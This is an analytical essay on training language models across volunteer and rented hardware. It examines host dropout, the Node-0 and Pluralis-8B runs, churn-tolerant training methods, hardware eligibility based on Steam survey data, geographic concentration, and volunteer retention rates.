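Suppose an organizer has split a model into seven pipeline stages and assigned 15 equally fast hosts to each, 105 in all. The hosts in a stage hold copies of the same layers. Then the owner of a host in the third stage starts a game, and the host drops out.

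When a host in the third stage drops out, its unfinished work is lost. Another host in that stage can redo the work within seconds if some machine has kept the input. Otherwise, the hosts must process the text again from the first stage.

The next averaging round is then one host short. The 15 copies of the stage train on different text, so their weights drift apart until the hosts average them. An average of 14 copies is almost as good as an average of 15, so a host that leaves between rounds does little harm. Leaving during a round is worse, because the hosts usually divide the averaging among themselves. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes three hosts that each average a third of the weights. If one fails midway, nobody averages its third, and every host carries on with its own version of those weights. A fourth host that arrives too late for the round takes its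 next step from out-of-date weights. In both cases the copies stay further apart, which makes the work done on one less useful to the others.

Meanwhile the third stage is one host short. All text has to pass through all seven stages, so the whole pipeline slows by about 7%, even though less than 1% of the hardware has left. The slowdown would be the same if five hosts left five different stages, but if all five left the same stage, the pipeline would lose a third of its speed.

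The organizer can send a replacement to the third stage, but the newcomer has to download the stage's current weights first. For 10 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second connection:

10 × 8,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits per second = 800 seconds

That is 22% of a one-hour session and 0.3% of a three-day one. Without pipeline stages, a departure couldn't make a stage fall behind and would lose only the work of the host that left. But each new host would have to download the entire model. At 16 bits per weight, a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 GB, which takes 3.2 hours to download at the same speed.

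### Node-0

Pluralis Research, which develops software for training models on other people's hardware, has run two public tests of how much dropout a real run can withstand. The first, Node-0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens (word fragments) in just over three weeks in 2025. Snewin reports 303 active participants and more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

Most of those 1,700 GPUs can't have been in heavy use at the same time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, which is 1.6 × 10^21 operations for this model, or about 890 trillion per second over three weeks. An RTX 3090 does 35.6 trillion per second by Snewin's figures, so 25 of them at full speed could have trained it in that time. The actual GPUs were often idle, waiting for the network, so several times as many were probably online.

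Contributions were also very unequal. Snewin counts 78 participants who each supplied more than an exaFLOP, or 10^18 operations, which an RTX 3090 at full speed could do in eight hours. The other 225 participants, three-quarters of the total, therefore supplied at most 14% of the work.

Churn disrupted averaging the most. The hosts in a stage exchanged compressed gradients at every step and waited for the exchange to finish. These exchanges failed so often because of departures and bad connections that Pluralis let training continue with incomplete averages rather than repeat the exchanges. Some hosts averaged with only 10% of their peers. To keep the hosts' weights from drifting too far apart, the hosts also averaged a small sample of them every five steps, and the software removed any host that failed two exchanges in a row.

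New hosts also caused problems. They had to download 2.4 GB per layer, and a host that was still more than five rounds behind when the download finished had to start it again. The software also gave new hosts priority for work so that it could measure their speed. This left fast machines underused when slow ones kept joining and leaving, until Pluralis moved new hosts to the back of the queue. The model's error still followed that of a comparable centralised run.

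### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis redesigned the system for its second run, which lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, compared with roughly 20,000 for Node-0.

Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages. The first and last ran only on Pluralis's own cloud machines, and outside contributors could join the five in between. Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU, pass each piece of text from stage to stage and keep the intermediate results, so if a host disappears, the trainer can send the same input to another host in that stage. Faster hosts get more of the work, and a host that stops announcing itself soon drops off the trainers' lists.

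Averaging now happens in the background while training continues. Every 20 steps, the hosts in a stage average a different 5% of their weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. Only Pluralis's machines do the averaging. Contributors send in their weights and receive the results, so one that drops out midway can't leave a slice of the model unaveraged.

With these changes, the run lost little when a machine left, but new machines took a long time to join. A contributor's machine started from a saved copy of its stage, which Pluralis refreshed every 500 steps, so the copy was usually hours old. For the first 400 steps the machine only received averages, because at 5% per round it takes 20 rounds to replace all the stale weights. For another 100 steps it processed text without counting towards the run's progress, so that its optimizer, the software that turns gradients into weight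 changes, could rebuild its running averages of recent gradients. A step took about 50 seconds, so a new machine needed about seven hours before it contributed to the run.

The download was a small part of the delay. The amount of data in each averaging round implies that a middle stage and its optimizer data came to about 11 GB, which would take about seven minutes to download at the required minimum of 200 megabits per second. Most of the seven hours came from averaging so few weights at a time, which also allows the run to use ordinary internet connections.

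A gaming PC whose owner plays for four hours every evening is available for at most 20 hours a day, and would spend seven of them, or 35%, catching up. If sessions were like those of the random SETI@home hosts, three-quarters of them would end before the machine had contributed anything, and about a quarter of the available time would be wasted.

The machines in Pluralis-8B stayed much longer than that. From 20 May, when the first wave of outside machines joined, until the end of the run 34 days later, about 61 of them were connected at a time. With the run's 607 departures, that gives:

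61 machines × 34 days ÷ 607 departures ≈ 3.4 days per stay

The 3.4-day figure is the length of one stay, not a machine's whole time in the run, because returning machines are counted again. On average, each of the 330 machines that took part was connected for about 6.3 days in total, over two stays. With stays of 3.4 days, catching up took between 8% and 9% of the connected time.

Pluralis admitted at most about 60 outside machines at once, and those that got in had typically waited 5.8 hours for a place. An owner who left for an evening could expect another wait and then another seven hours of catching up, which may be one reason the stays were so long. Even so, these machines dropped out far more often than data-centre hardware does. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Departures from Pluralis-8B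 were about 600 times as frequent per GPU per day.

### Efficiency and the operator's share

Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could in theory have done, which is 63% of the figure for a similar model on H100s in a data centre. The 63% slightly overstates its relative training efficiency, because the model learned a little less from the text it processed than a centralised reference run did.

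Dropout explains only part of the missing 37%. The machines also waited for data, and they repeated the forward calculation for each piece of text instead of storing its results, which adds roughly a third to the arithmetic. Dropout's clearest effect is the need for spare capacity. Avraham and colleagues gave the middle stages more hosts than they needed so that departures would not slow the pipeline. Those stages had twice as much peak compute per layer as the first stage, and their GPUs were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 87% in the first stage. Slower connections also account for some of that gap.

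The run was small by data-centre standards. Its GPUs had a combined peak of about 39,700 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), equal to that of 40 H100s, but at 63% efficiency they did the work of about 25.

Much of that hardware belonged to Pluralis. The company ran 44 of the roughly 105 machines, with eight on the first stage, 16 on the last and four on each of the middle stages. The first and last stages had 30% of the peak compute. Their machines averaged 504 TFLOP/s, which matches the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. If Pluralis used the same card for its 20 machines in the middle stages, it supplied about 56% of the total, and the outside contributors supplied the equivalent of about 18 H100s. These estimates are inferred from the averages, but Pluralis's share can't be much below 30% on any assumption.

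The company's machines also made the run much safer than it would have been on strangers' computers alone. They trained the first 5,000 steps by themselves, so training would have slowed but not stopped if every contributor had left. They also did all the averaging and held up-to-date copies of every stage. An organizer without such machines would have to give these jobs to hosts that might leave at any moment, as happened with the averaging in Node-0.

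### How much failure a run can absorb

Before the public run, Avraham and colleagues tested what happens when machines drop out during an averaging round. They disconnected one, then three, then five simulated contributors that were sending their weights. The other machines were unaffected, and more than 90% of the data still arrived. Disconnecting four of the machines that do the averaging left that round incomplete, but later rounds ran normally.

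Pluralis ran separate tests on a model with about a billion parameters to find the point at which failed averaging starts to harm learning. It made some hosts fail one round in five, others every second round and others every round. Learning slowed badly between about steps 9,000 and 12,000, when fewer than roughly 85% of the expected hosts were completing each round, and recovered after the failing hosts had left. Pluralis therefore had hosts shut themselves down after failing two of any three consecutive rounds.

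The 85% threshold comes from one run of a small model, so it is only a rough guide. It applies to the share of hosts listed for a round that complete it. Hosts that leave soon drop off the list, so losing 15% of them doesn't necessarily make a run fail. Rounds in Pluralis-8B were about 17 minutes apart. Even if hosts stayed only ten hours on average, fewer than 3% would leave between one round and the next. Ordinary churn is therefore unlikely to push a run below the threshold, but bad connections or a large group leaving together could. In the stage of the public run that Avraham and colleagues examined, the machines doing the averaging usually received 99% to 100% of the data they expected.

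Another test had about 87 joins and 87 departures, and some hosts did ten times as much work as others. The model learned about as fast as in a run with identical, permanent hosts, except during a deliberate stress period. Thirty-six badly connected machines joined in that period. Seven of them shut themselves down after repeated failures, and learning picked up again afterwards.

Near step 40,000 of the public run, a large group of contributors' machines left at the same time. Avraham and colleagues suggest that somebody may have withdrawn several machines, or that a provider or network had a fault. Only 176 people or organisations ran the 330 machines, so one contributor could withdraw several at once. The model's error was briefly disturbed but returned to its earlier course within a few thousand steps, or very roughly two days, without anyone intervening. Throughput had also dropped at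 around step 38,000 because one middle stage had lost much of its compute, and this may have been part of the same event.

New machines need seven hours to catch up, so they can't fill a gap like that quickly. Pluralis also limited how many machines could join at a time, because every arrival disturbs the shared directory that machines use to find each other. After outsiders first joined, lookups in that directory took about ten times as long. A reserve for sudden departures therefore has to be made up of machines that are already connected and up to date, which is another reason for the spare capacity in the middle stages.

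### Other ways to tolerate churn

Pluralis keeps a copy of every input on a trainer so that it can recover the work of a host that leaves. *Go With The Flow* describes a way to recover that work without trainers. If a host crashes while error signals are travelling back, SWARM, an earlier system for training over the internet, repeats the whole pass through the pipeline. The system in *Go With The Flow* finds the last working host before the gap and the first one after it, and sends only the missing work through a substitute.

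The benefit is large, but dropout still slows training considerably. In a test with 18 simulated hosts of unequal capacity, each piece of text took 1.15 minutes to process when no hosts left. With a 10% chance that a host would crash or rejoin in any given step, it took 2.45 minutes, compared with 4.53 for SWARM. At 20%, it took 3.47 minutes, three times as long as with no dropout. The results varied widely between repetitions.

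Those churn rates are far higher than in any of the public runs. With stays of 3.4 days and steps of 50 seconds, a machine in Pluralis-8B had about a one in 5,900 chance of leaving during a given step. The test therefore compares the two systems under extreme conditions, and its results can't be used to predict how much a real run would slow down.

*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) covers a worse case, in which every host in a stage leaves and the stage's weights are lost. The usual protection is to save the model regularly to reliable storage. For a 70-billion-parameter model with its optimizer data, that means sending about 700 GB, which takes three hours over a single 500-megabit connection. Alternatively, each host can also hold the next stage and repeat part of that stage's calculations, which uses extra memory and time even when nothing goes wrong.

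Their own method replaces the lost stage with a weighted average of the stages on either side, giving more weight to the one that is still changing faster, and relies on further training to repair the damage. This can work because neighbouring layers of a language model do partly similar jobs. The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, so an extended version swaps each of them with its neighbour for half of the text, which trains the neighbour to do the same job.

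Blagoev and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with a simulated network and a 5% to 16% chance per hour of losing a stage. At the two lower rates, 5% and 10%, it finished up to 12% sooner than the method that repeats calculations. They consider these rates pessimistic. But 10% per hour is realistic for a stage that depends on one home computer, since it corresponds to an average session of about ten hours. With a dozen hosts per stage, a stage would disappear only if all of them left together.

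Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred active volunteers, most training steps had at least one participant with network trouble. With 300 volunteers, a failure rate of 0.23% each would spoil half of all averaging rounds that need every volunteer. Their software therefore averages in small groups, so that a failure affects only the group it happens in. It changes the groups between rounds, and after a few rounds everyone has the overall average.

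Dropout matters much less in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Most machines only generate answers, and a central trainer updates the weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives each machine a time limit and reassigns its work if the limit expires, much as SETI@home did with its tasks. Sending a full 8-billion-parameter model, about 16 GB, takes 128 seconds at a gigabit per second. But only about 1% of the weights change in each step, so sending just the changes cuts the data by a factor of 79. The system came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre.

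Ruan and colleagues used rented cloud GPUs in up to four regions, so home connections would be a harder test. Their saving also depends on the tiny weight changes typical of this stage. In initial training, as in the Node-0 and Pluralis-8B runs, far more of the weights change at every step.

### Who tried to join Pluralis-8B

The number of machines in Pluralis-8B is a poor measure of how many people wanted to take part, because the run was full within two days of opening. Avraham and colleagues logged 3.3 million requests to join and turned down 99.98% of them, mostly for lack of room. The request count overstates demand, because the software retried automatically. All the requests came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in.

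Many of the 404 did not try for long. Half of those who gave up did so within eight minutes, and a quarter stopped after a single request. About one in five of those admitted got in on the first try, while the slowest tenth waited at least two days. About half of the admitted addresses later returned for another stay.

Judging by the log, total demand was probably between two and three times the number of places, with no sign of thousands of owners waiting to get in. On a typical day, join requests came from only tens of addresses. If 50 were waiting, each with 1.6 machines like the admitted ones, the run without the cap would have grown from about 61 outside machines to about 140. If the 404 had behaved like the 208, it would have grown to about 180. Both estimates are crude, because an address isn't necessarily one person, some owners may not have bothered to apply to a full run, and others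 had hardware that didn't qualify.

Many of the machines that joined were probably not home computers. The median machine had 504 GB of memory, and some had 2 TB. A gaming PC typically has between 16 and 64 GB, and hardly any desktop motherboards support 504 GB. Most likely, many contributors used servers, either their own or rented by the hour, that contained consumer graphics cards. The median download speed of 703 megabits per second is consistent with this, but some homes have connections that fast.

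Of the machines that ever joined the Pluralis-8B run, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. Most of the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card that Pluralis also allowed. By late June the two gaming cards accounted for only about 40% of the connected machines, or some 24 cards, and the L40S had become the most common model. Pluralis-8B shows that a run can cope with this kind of hardware and these connections, but it is weak evidence that owners of gaming PCs will lend them for weeks at a time.

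### Participation in other open runs

The table compares the total number of participants with the number active at once, for runs with both figures reported. Participants are devices in the first row and machines with one GPU each in the last. Each Covenant-72B participant has at least eight data-centre GPUs.

| Run | Took part at any time | Active at once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali language model (2021) | 91 | 15 to 35 | 3 to 6 |
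| Covenant-72B (2026) | at least 70 | 24.4 on average | at least 2.9 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 | about 61 | 5.4 |

The ratios are fairly similar, but they depend on how long a run lasts and how many places it has. If a run with 61 places lasted twice as long with the same turnover, the total would keep rising while the number active stayed the same.

The Bengali run is the only one of the three whose organizers set no limit on how much hardware people could contribute or for how long. It was also a tiny run, with a model of 17 million parameters. Diskin and colleagues added 16 rented cloud GPUs to the volunteers' devices, and together these trained the model 1.8 times as fast as eight V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017. The median volunteer supplied about a day and a half of GPU time across all their devices during the eight-day run. Activity fell in the last three days, probably because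 the volunteers could see on a public chart that the model had stopped improving.

In a controlled test, Diskin and colleagues also added eight machines that alternated between eight hours on and eight hours off to 16 permanent ones with mixed connections. Training stayed stable and reached 74% of the speed of 16 machines with data-centre connections. Long, regular absences are therefore manageable for a small model, because a returning machine can download the weights quickly.

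Covenant-72B shows that participation can fall short even when an organizer wants only a few contributors. Lidin and colleagues had room for 20 contributions per round and used 16.9 on average, so the run took about 18% longer than it would have with every place filled. Midway through, they saw that they had too few participants to reach their target amount of text on schedule, so they extended the schedule by holding the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, constant for 13,500 steps, or about six and a half days. Approved participants trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet on at most 14 machines at once, with 112 H100s in total.

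## Which machines qualify and where they are

The Pluralis-8B run admitted only machines with at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds (ms).

The organizer sets these filters and can change them. Avraham and colleagues kept the thresholds in a database they could edit during the run. They also required each machine to accept incoming connections from the others, which for a home computer usually means opening a port on the router. This is impossible when an internet provider puts many customers behind one shared address, as some do, so fewer homes qualify than would on speed alone.

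### Graphics memory

The best evidence on gaming hardware is the monthly user survey of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, but its graphics memory table is unreliable for cards with a lot of memory. Valve (2026), which runs Steam, reported that 7.4% of surveyed computers had 24 GB or more of graphics memory in September 2026, but the cards of that size listed by name (the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX) add up to only 1.8%. HotHardware suspects that the memory table includes many graphics circuits built into processors, which use the computer's main memory.

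The table is also unstable. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) puts the share of 24 GB cards at 2.32% in November, less than half of September's 5.50%. In TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), the 8 GB and 12 GB groups each gain about 8 percentage points in November, with no matching change in the card models. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the swings look like a sampling error or a change in detection. The count of named cards is steadier, with the four large models totaling 1.9% in August and 1.8% in September.

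Steam's survey also covers laptops and computers with no separate card. The desktop cards that Valve lists by name are in about 66% of the surveyed systems, so cards with 24 GB or more make up about 2.7% of named desktop cards. If the same share applied to the 183 million add-in boards that Jon Peddie Research forecasts for 2029, nearly 5 million would have 24 GB or more. That is probably too high, since some boards are in office computers whose owners never needed a fast card. The Pluralis-8B run also used only five Nvidia models, and only two of them, the RTX 4090 and 5090, appear in Steam's list, at 1.0% of systems.

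### Main memory

The requirement for 80 GB of main memory excludes more gaming PCs than the graphics card requirement does. Only 0.53% of the computers in Valve's September table have more than 64 GB. Even if all of them had a separate desktop graphics card, they would make up only 0.8% of the computers with such a card.

Pluralis required so much main memory because its software kept the optimizer's data there, which left the graphics memory free for other work. This requirement favours servers over gaming PCs, which may partly explain why so few home computers seem to have joined.

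### Home connections

Most home connections fall short of 200 Mbit/s. SpeedOf.Me (2026), a browser-based speed test, reports medians of 92 Mbit/s down and 39 Mbit/s up for desktop computers in the first half of 2026. ISPreview (2026) gives the same study's worldwide median download speed as 33.9 Mbit/s. That is below the medians for both desktop and mobile tests, so it can't be the median of all tests and probably gives each of the 119 countries equal weight. The desktop figure is probably closer to what gaming PCs have, though slow Wi-Fi and people's choice of cheap packages also lower speed test results.

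The share of desktops that reach 200 Mbit/s depends on how widely speeds vary. It is about 24% if speeds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and, as assumed here, about two-thirds of connections are within a factor of three of the median.

Upload speed is a bigger problem. The published entry rule covered only downloads, but a host in a middle stage sends almost as much as it receives. Avraham and colleagues estimated the worst case by adding two kinds of traffic:

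pipeline traffic + averaging traffic ≈ 40 + 145 ≈ 186 Mbit/s in each direction

Passing compressed results and error signals between stages takes 40 Mbit/s, and sending 5% of a stage's weights as 32-bit numbers within ten seconds takes another 145 Mbit/s. Using 16-bit numbers for the weights lowers the total from 185 to 113 Mbit/s. The stability tests behind the 200 Mbit/s rule gave each simulated contributor equal upload and download speeds. Assuming the same spread as before, only about 7% of desktop connections could upload at 200 Mbit/s.

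The type of connection matters a great deal because upload speeds vary widely. The median AT&T Fiber customer gets 375 Mbit/s down and 321 Mbit/s up (IEEE ComSoc, *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*, 2026). The median customer of T-Mobile's home internet, which runs over a mobile network, gets 222.7 Mbit/s down and 18.1 Mbit/s up (IEEE ComSoc, *Ookla*, 2026). Both customers pass the download rule. But a typical contributor to Pluralis-8B handled about 80 pieces of text a minute and used about 18 Mbit/s to send the results, which would leave the T-Mobile customer almost no upload capacity for averaging.

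Many more homes would qualify if hosts sent their weights more slowly. Averaging rounds in Pluralis-8B were about 17 minutes apart, so a host doesn't need to send its weights within ten seconds. If it took a minute, averaging would need about 24 Mbit/s, and a typical host would need about 42 Mbit/s of upload in total. Slightly fewer than half of desktop connections have that much. In Pluralis's tests at 50 and 100 Mbit/s, more rounds were incomplete than at 200 Mbit/s, but nearly all the data still arrived.

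Delay depends mostly on location. SpeedOf.Me's median delay for desktops is 35 ms, well under the limit, but a speed test usually connects to a nearby server. A training host has to exchange data with the other machines in the run, wherever they are.

### Why the filters don't multiply

Multiplying the shares that pass each filter, with delay left out for now, gives:

2.7% × 0.8% × 24% ≈ 0.005%

That would be fewer than 10,000 of the 183 million boards. The calculation is valid only if RTX 4090 owners are no more likely than other gamers to have a lot of main memory and a fast connection. But people who spend heavily on a graphics card have probably spent more on the rest of the computer, and are more likely to live somewhere with fibre. If, at the other extreme, everyone who passes the strictest filter also passed the others, the share would be 0.8%, or about 1.5 million boards, which is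 150 times as many.

The survey narrows this range a little. For every 1.77 computers with a large card, only 0.53 have more than 64 GB of main memory. At most 30% of large-card owners can therefore pass the memory filter, even if nobody else owns that much. Some of those computers will be Macs or work machines with smaller cards, so 15% is a reasonable guess. If half of these owners also have a fast enough connection, the result is:

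2.7% × 15% × 50% ≈ 0.2%

That is about 370,000 boards. The 15% and the 50% are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of two. Valve could settle the first guess by publishing how many computers have both a large card and a large main memory, but its tables cover one component at a time.

### What a lower memory requirement gains

Main memory is the easiest requirement to relax. A middle stage of Pluralis-8B had about 900 million weights, which take up about 11 GB with their optimizer data. Gradients and a working copy for averaging bring the total to about 18 GB. The software also needs memory for other things, but 32 GB might be enough with some engineering. In September, 49% of surveyed computers had at least 32 GB, and most owners of large cards presumably do.

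Accepting graphics cards with less memory would make far more machines eligible. The table adds up the named desktop cards in Valve's September list. Some totals are ranges because certain models, such as the RTX 5060 Ti, come in two memory sizes that Steam does not distinguish.

| Minimum graphics memory | Share of surveyed systems | Share of named desktop cards | Out of 183 million boards |
|---|---|---|---|
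| 24 GB | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5 million |
| 16 GB | 10–17% | 15–26% | 28–48 million |
| 12 GB | 26–33% | 38–49% | 70–90 million |
| 8 GB | 53–57% | 79–86% | 145–157 million |

Lowering the minimum memory from 24 GB to 16 GB multiplies the number of qualifying cards by roughly six to ten, and lowering it to 8 GB multiplies the number by about 30. Total compute would grow less, because cards with less memory are usually slower.

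Cards with 16 GB might work without changing how the model is split. Hosts in the middle stages could merge waiting pieces of text into larger batches if they had enough memory, but they processed only 1.1 pieces at a time on average. The weights and gradients of one stage take about 7 GB as 32-bit numbers, and the intermediate results for a single piece of text take perhaps 3 GB more, so a 16 GB card could probably hold them all.

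With 16 GB cards, 32 GB of main memory and the slower averaging schedule, a rough estimate of the eligible share is:

20% × 75% × 50% ≈ 7%

The 20% is near the middle of the table's range. The 75% is based on the assumption that owners of these cards are more likely than other gamers to have 32 GB. With these figures, relaxing the requirements raises the eligible share from about 0.2% to about 7%, or about 14 million boards, before accounting for location.

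### What smaller cards cost in communication

An 8 GB card could not hold a middle stage of Pluralis-8B, so the organizer would have to cut the model into smaller pieces. Splitting each of the five four-layer middle stages in half would lengthen the pipeline from seven stages to twelve. Each piece of text returns to its trainer after every stage, so it would make 24 round trips over the forward and backward passes instead of 14. The ten extra trips would add 0.28 seconds at the contributors' median delay of 28 ms, or 0.8 seconds at 80 ms.

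Adding trainers can hide this delay by keeping more pieces of text in progress at once. But each trainer joins the run's shared directory of machines, which Avraham and colleagues say slows down disproportionately as it grows.

Halving the layers on each host also halves its calculation, but its traffic per piece of text stays the same. In the public run, a typical middle-stage host calculated for 276 ms per piece and waited 139 ms for data. With half the layers, the same card would calculate for about 138 ms, so it would spend about as long waiting as calculating. A card half as fast would still take 276 ms, so it could keep up. With either card, the run would move about twice as much data between the middle stages for the same amount of training.

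With smaller stages, a new host has half as much to download. Each host also moves half as much data per averaging round, so fewer rounds should fail.

Avraham and colleagues argue that communication gets easier as models grow, but this mainly helps an organizer whose hosts gain memory as the model grows. Doubling a model's width, the number of values that represent each token, doubles the traffic between stages and quadruples both the calculation and the memory each layer needs. A card of the same size can then hold only a quarter as many layers, so it does the same amount of calculation for twice the traffic. Better compression could offset most of this extra traffic. Between Pluralis's 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the width grew 2.5 times but the compressed signal grew only about 1.3 times.

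If a model is large enough, even a single layer won't fit on a smaller card. Llama 3 405B has about 3.2 billion weights per layer. At 16 bits, these take 6.4 GB and their gradients take another 6.4 GB, which is too much for an 8 GB or 12 GB card. The relaxed requirements therefore suit models of Pluralis-8B's size much better than they suit frontier models.

### Where the machines are

Volunteer computing was concentrated in a few countries. In the 2006 SETI@home data, the United States had about 40% of the hosts, or some 133,000, and the top ten countries together had about 76%.

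The nearest equivalent for today's gaming PCs is the language people use Steam in. Valve reports each language's share for September and the change since August.

| Language | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 38.3% | 34.2% |
| Simplified Chinese | 24.0% | 31.4% |
| Russian | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| German | 2.7% | 2.5% |

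Steam users' language only roughly indicates where they live, since people in many countries use Steam in English. The samples are also erratic, with the share of Simplified Chinese rising 30.74 percentage points in February 2026, which Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) treats as an obvious error. Still, English and Simplified Chinese together made up more than 60% in both months of the table. Mainland China alone may have a quarter of the world's gaming PCs, so an organizer who can't recruit there, or can't move data in and out fast enough, loses a large part of the installed base.

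The evidence from open training runs is less direct. A public dashboard showed where the Pluralis-8B machines were, but Avraham and colleagues report only the machines' network delays. Half of the contributors' machines had a delay of 28 ms or less. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a 28 ms round trip can reach at most about 2,800 km, and less in practice because cables don't follow straight lines. At least half of the machines must therefore have been on or near the same continent as whatever they were measured against.

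There is even less evidence for rental marketplaces. Yu and colleagues trained a scheduler on a simulated marketplace, where it learned to place more than 80% of its tasks so that they avoided penalties for distance. That result follows largely from the built-in penalty, but it suggests that software which assigns work to scattered GPUs will tend to concentrate that work geographically.

### What concentration does to a run

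Hosts in one country go offline at similar times, and their owners face the same changes in electricity prices. If European hosts are 20% less available at night, an entirely European pool loses 20% of its machines every night, while one that is 40% European loses 8%.

The delay limit favors recruiting within one region anyway. Over typical cable routes, data can travel roughly from New York to London and back in 80 ms. From the eastern United States, that range covers North America and part of western Europe but not China, Japan or most of South America. Most hosts in a pool like SETI@home's might be within range. Chinese and Russian speakers alone make up about 40% of Steam users, and most of them are out of range. If about half of otherwise eligible machines are close enough, the eligible fraction falls to about 0.1% under the Pluralis-8B requirements and 3% to 4% under the relaxed ones.

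Distance also reduces the work that admitted hosts do. In Pluralis-8B, contributors with delays under 20 ms handled an average of 98 pieces of text a minute, compared with 58 for those between 60 and 80 ms. Part of the gap comes from hardware, because about half of the nearest machines had an L40S and none of the farthest did. But the L40S also did more work than the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated about 40% faster, so raw GPU speed was not what limited the work. Download speed made no difference above the 200 Mbit/s minimum.

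A single decision or fault can also remove many hosts at once. If 40% of a 10,000-machine pool is in one country and its government bans participation, 6,000 machines remain. To keep 10,000 after such a loss, the organizer would need about 16,700 beforehand. Bitcoin had a similar loss in 2021, when the network's computing power fell by about half within two months after China cracked down on mining.

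An outage at a large internet provider or a server-rental company would have a similar effect, though usually for hours rather than permanently. The mass departure from Pluralis-8B may have been a small example, because averaging in at least one middle stage also briefly got worse around then. Avraham and colleagues think network problems on the contributors' side most likely caused the averaging failures.

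Spreading the pool around the world reduces all of these risks. If three equal groups of hosts are eight hours apart and each is 20% less available for nine hours a night, the pool is about 7% below its peak for 21 hours a day, when it is night for only one group. For the other three hours, two nights overlap and the pool is about 13% below its peak. A pool in a single region would lose 20% each night, so the organizer would need more spare machines. A ban in one region would remove only a third of the global pool.

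But a pipeline that crosses oceans would be slow, and many of its hosts would exceed the 80 ms limit. The lost speed could easily outweigh the 7 to 13 percentage points gained at night. It would probably be better to build a complete pipeline in each region and have the regions average their weights only occasionally, as in DiLoCo. An extra 200 ms hardly matters when the exchange happens every 20 minutes. Each region would then need enough eligible hosts to fill every stage by itself, even at its quietest hour.

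## How many owners join and stay without pay

Ryabinin and Gusev based their proposal for volunteer training on a hypothetical pool of 100,000 ordinary desktops, which would have far more raw computing power than a $250 million server cluster. Volunteers leave, though, so an organizer who wants a pool of that size has to keep recruiting for as long as the run lasts. In a steady pool:

active hosts = arrival rate × mean host lifetime

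Host lifetime is the time from a host's first to its last contact with a project, including all the nights when the computer was off. In the SETI@home records of February 2006, the mean was 91 days. Keeping 100,000 hosts therefore takes:

100,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 1,100 new hosts a day

Not all of those 100,000 enrolled hosts are computing at any given time. If each is available 60% of the time, the organizer needs about 167,000 enrolled hosts to have 100,000 computing, and about 1,800 new hosts a day.

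The rule also applies only after the pool has had time to fill. If 1,100 hosts a day join from launch and leave at a constant rate, the pool has about 28,000 hosts after one month and 63,000 after three. A run lasting a few months would stay below its target throughout, unless the organizer started recruiting long before the run or had a burst of publicity at the start.

### How long hosts stay

The true mean lifetime was probably longer than 91 days. A host's full lifetime can be measured only after it stops contacting the project, so the hosts that stay longest are the most likely to be missing from the average. The records also covered a short period. According to Anderson, the first project based on BOINC started in 2004, so no host in the 2006 data could have had a recorded lifetime of much more than two years.

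Some computers recorded as leaving had in fact stayed. A computer can get a new identity when its owner reinstalls the software, and the project then counts one long stay as two shorter ones. If the true mean stay was twice as long as the measured one, 550 new hosts a day would be enough to maintain the pool of 100,000.

Folding@home's records are a useful check because they cover a longer period. Beberg and Pande, in *Constructing a Flexible Internet-Scale Time-Sharing System Using Deterministic Checkpointing*, followed 1.3 million hosts that ran the project's processor software between January 2006 and July 2009. They counted only hosts that took part for at least a full day and returned finished work. A new host's chance of leaving the next day was more than 5%. That daily chance fell below 1% by day 21 and levelled off at about 0.7% from day 60 to day 180.

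These rates imply that a little under half of new hosts remained after 60 days. If the loss stayed at 0.7% a day beyond day 180, the mean lifetime was about 100 days, close to the SETI@home figure. The mean lifetime depends on how the rate fell between the reported points, but reasonable curves give 97 to 109 days.

How long a host has already been enrolled therefore matters a great deal to an organizer. Hosts that have stayed for 60 days will stay for another 143 on average, with 0.7% of them leaving each day. Suppose a 90-day run starts with 100,000 hosts and recruits no more. Between 35,000 and 40,000 will still be enrolled at the end if they are all new, compared with about 53,000 if they have all been in the project for two months. An organizer could give volunteers other work for two months before the main run, although more than half of them would leave during that time.

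Both projects made leaving easy. Beberg and Pande note that Folding@home's volunteers made no long-term commitment and that the project told them there was no real loss if they left. The organizers of a training run could ask owners to commit for a month or two, which might keep them longer but would probably also put some people off joining.

### Participation as a share of all computers

In 2006, volunteer projects used about 1 million of the world's 1 billion PCs, or 0.1%. The researchers who analysed the SETI@home hosts that year expected the share to rise to between 1% and 10%. Anderson's slides from 2011 and his description of BOINC, written in December 2018, show that it fell instead.

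| Year | Computers taking part | All PCs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 2011 | 800,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.05% |
| 2018 | 700,000 | more than 2 billion | at most 0.035% |

The decline has probably continued, since SETI@home, long the best-known BOINC project, stopped sending out work in March 2020.

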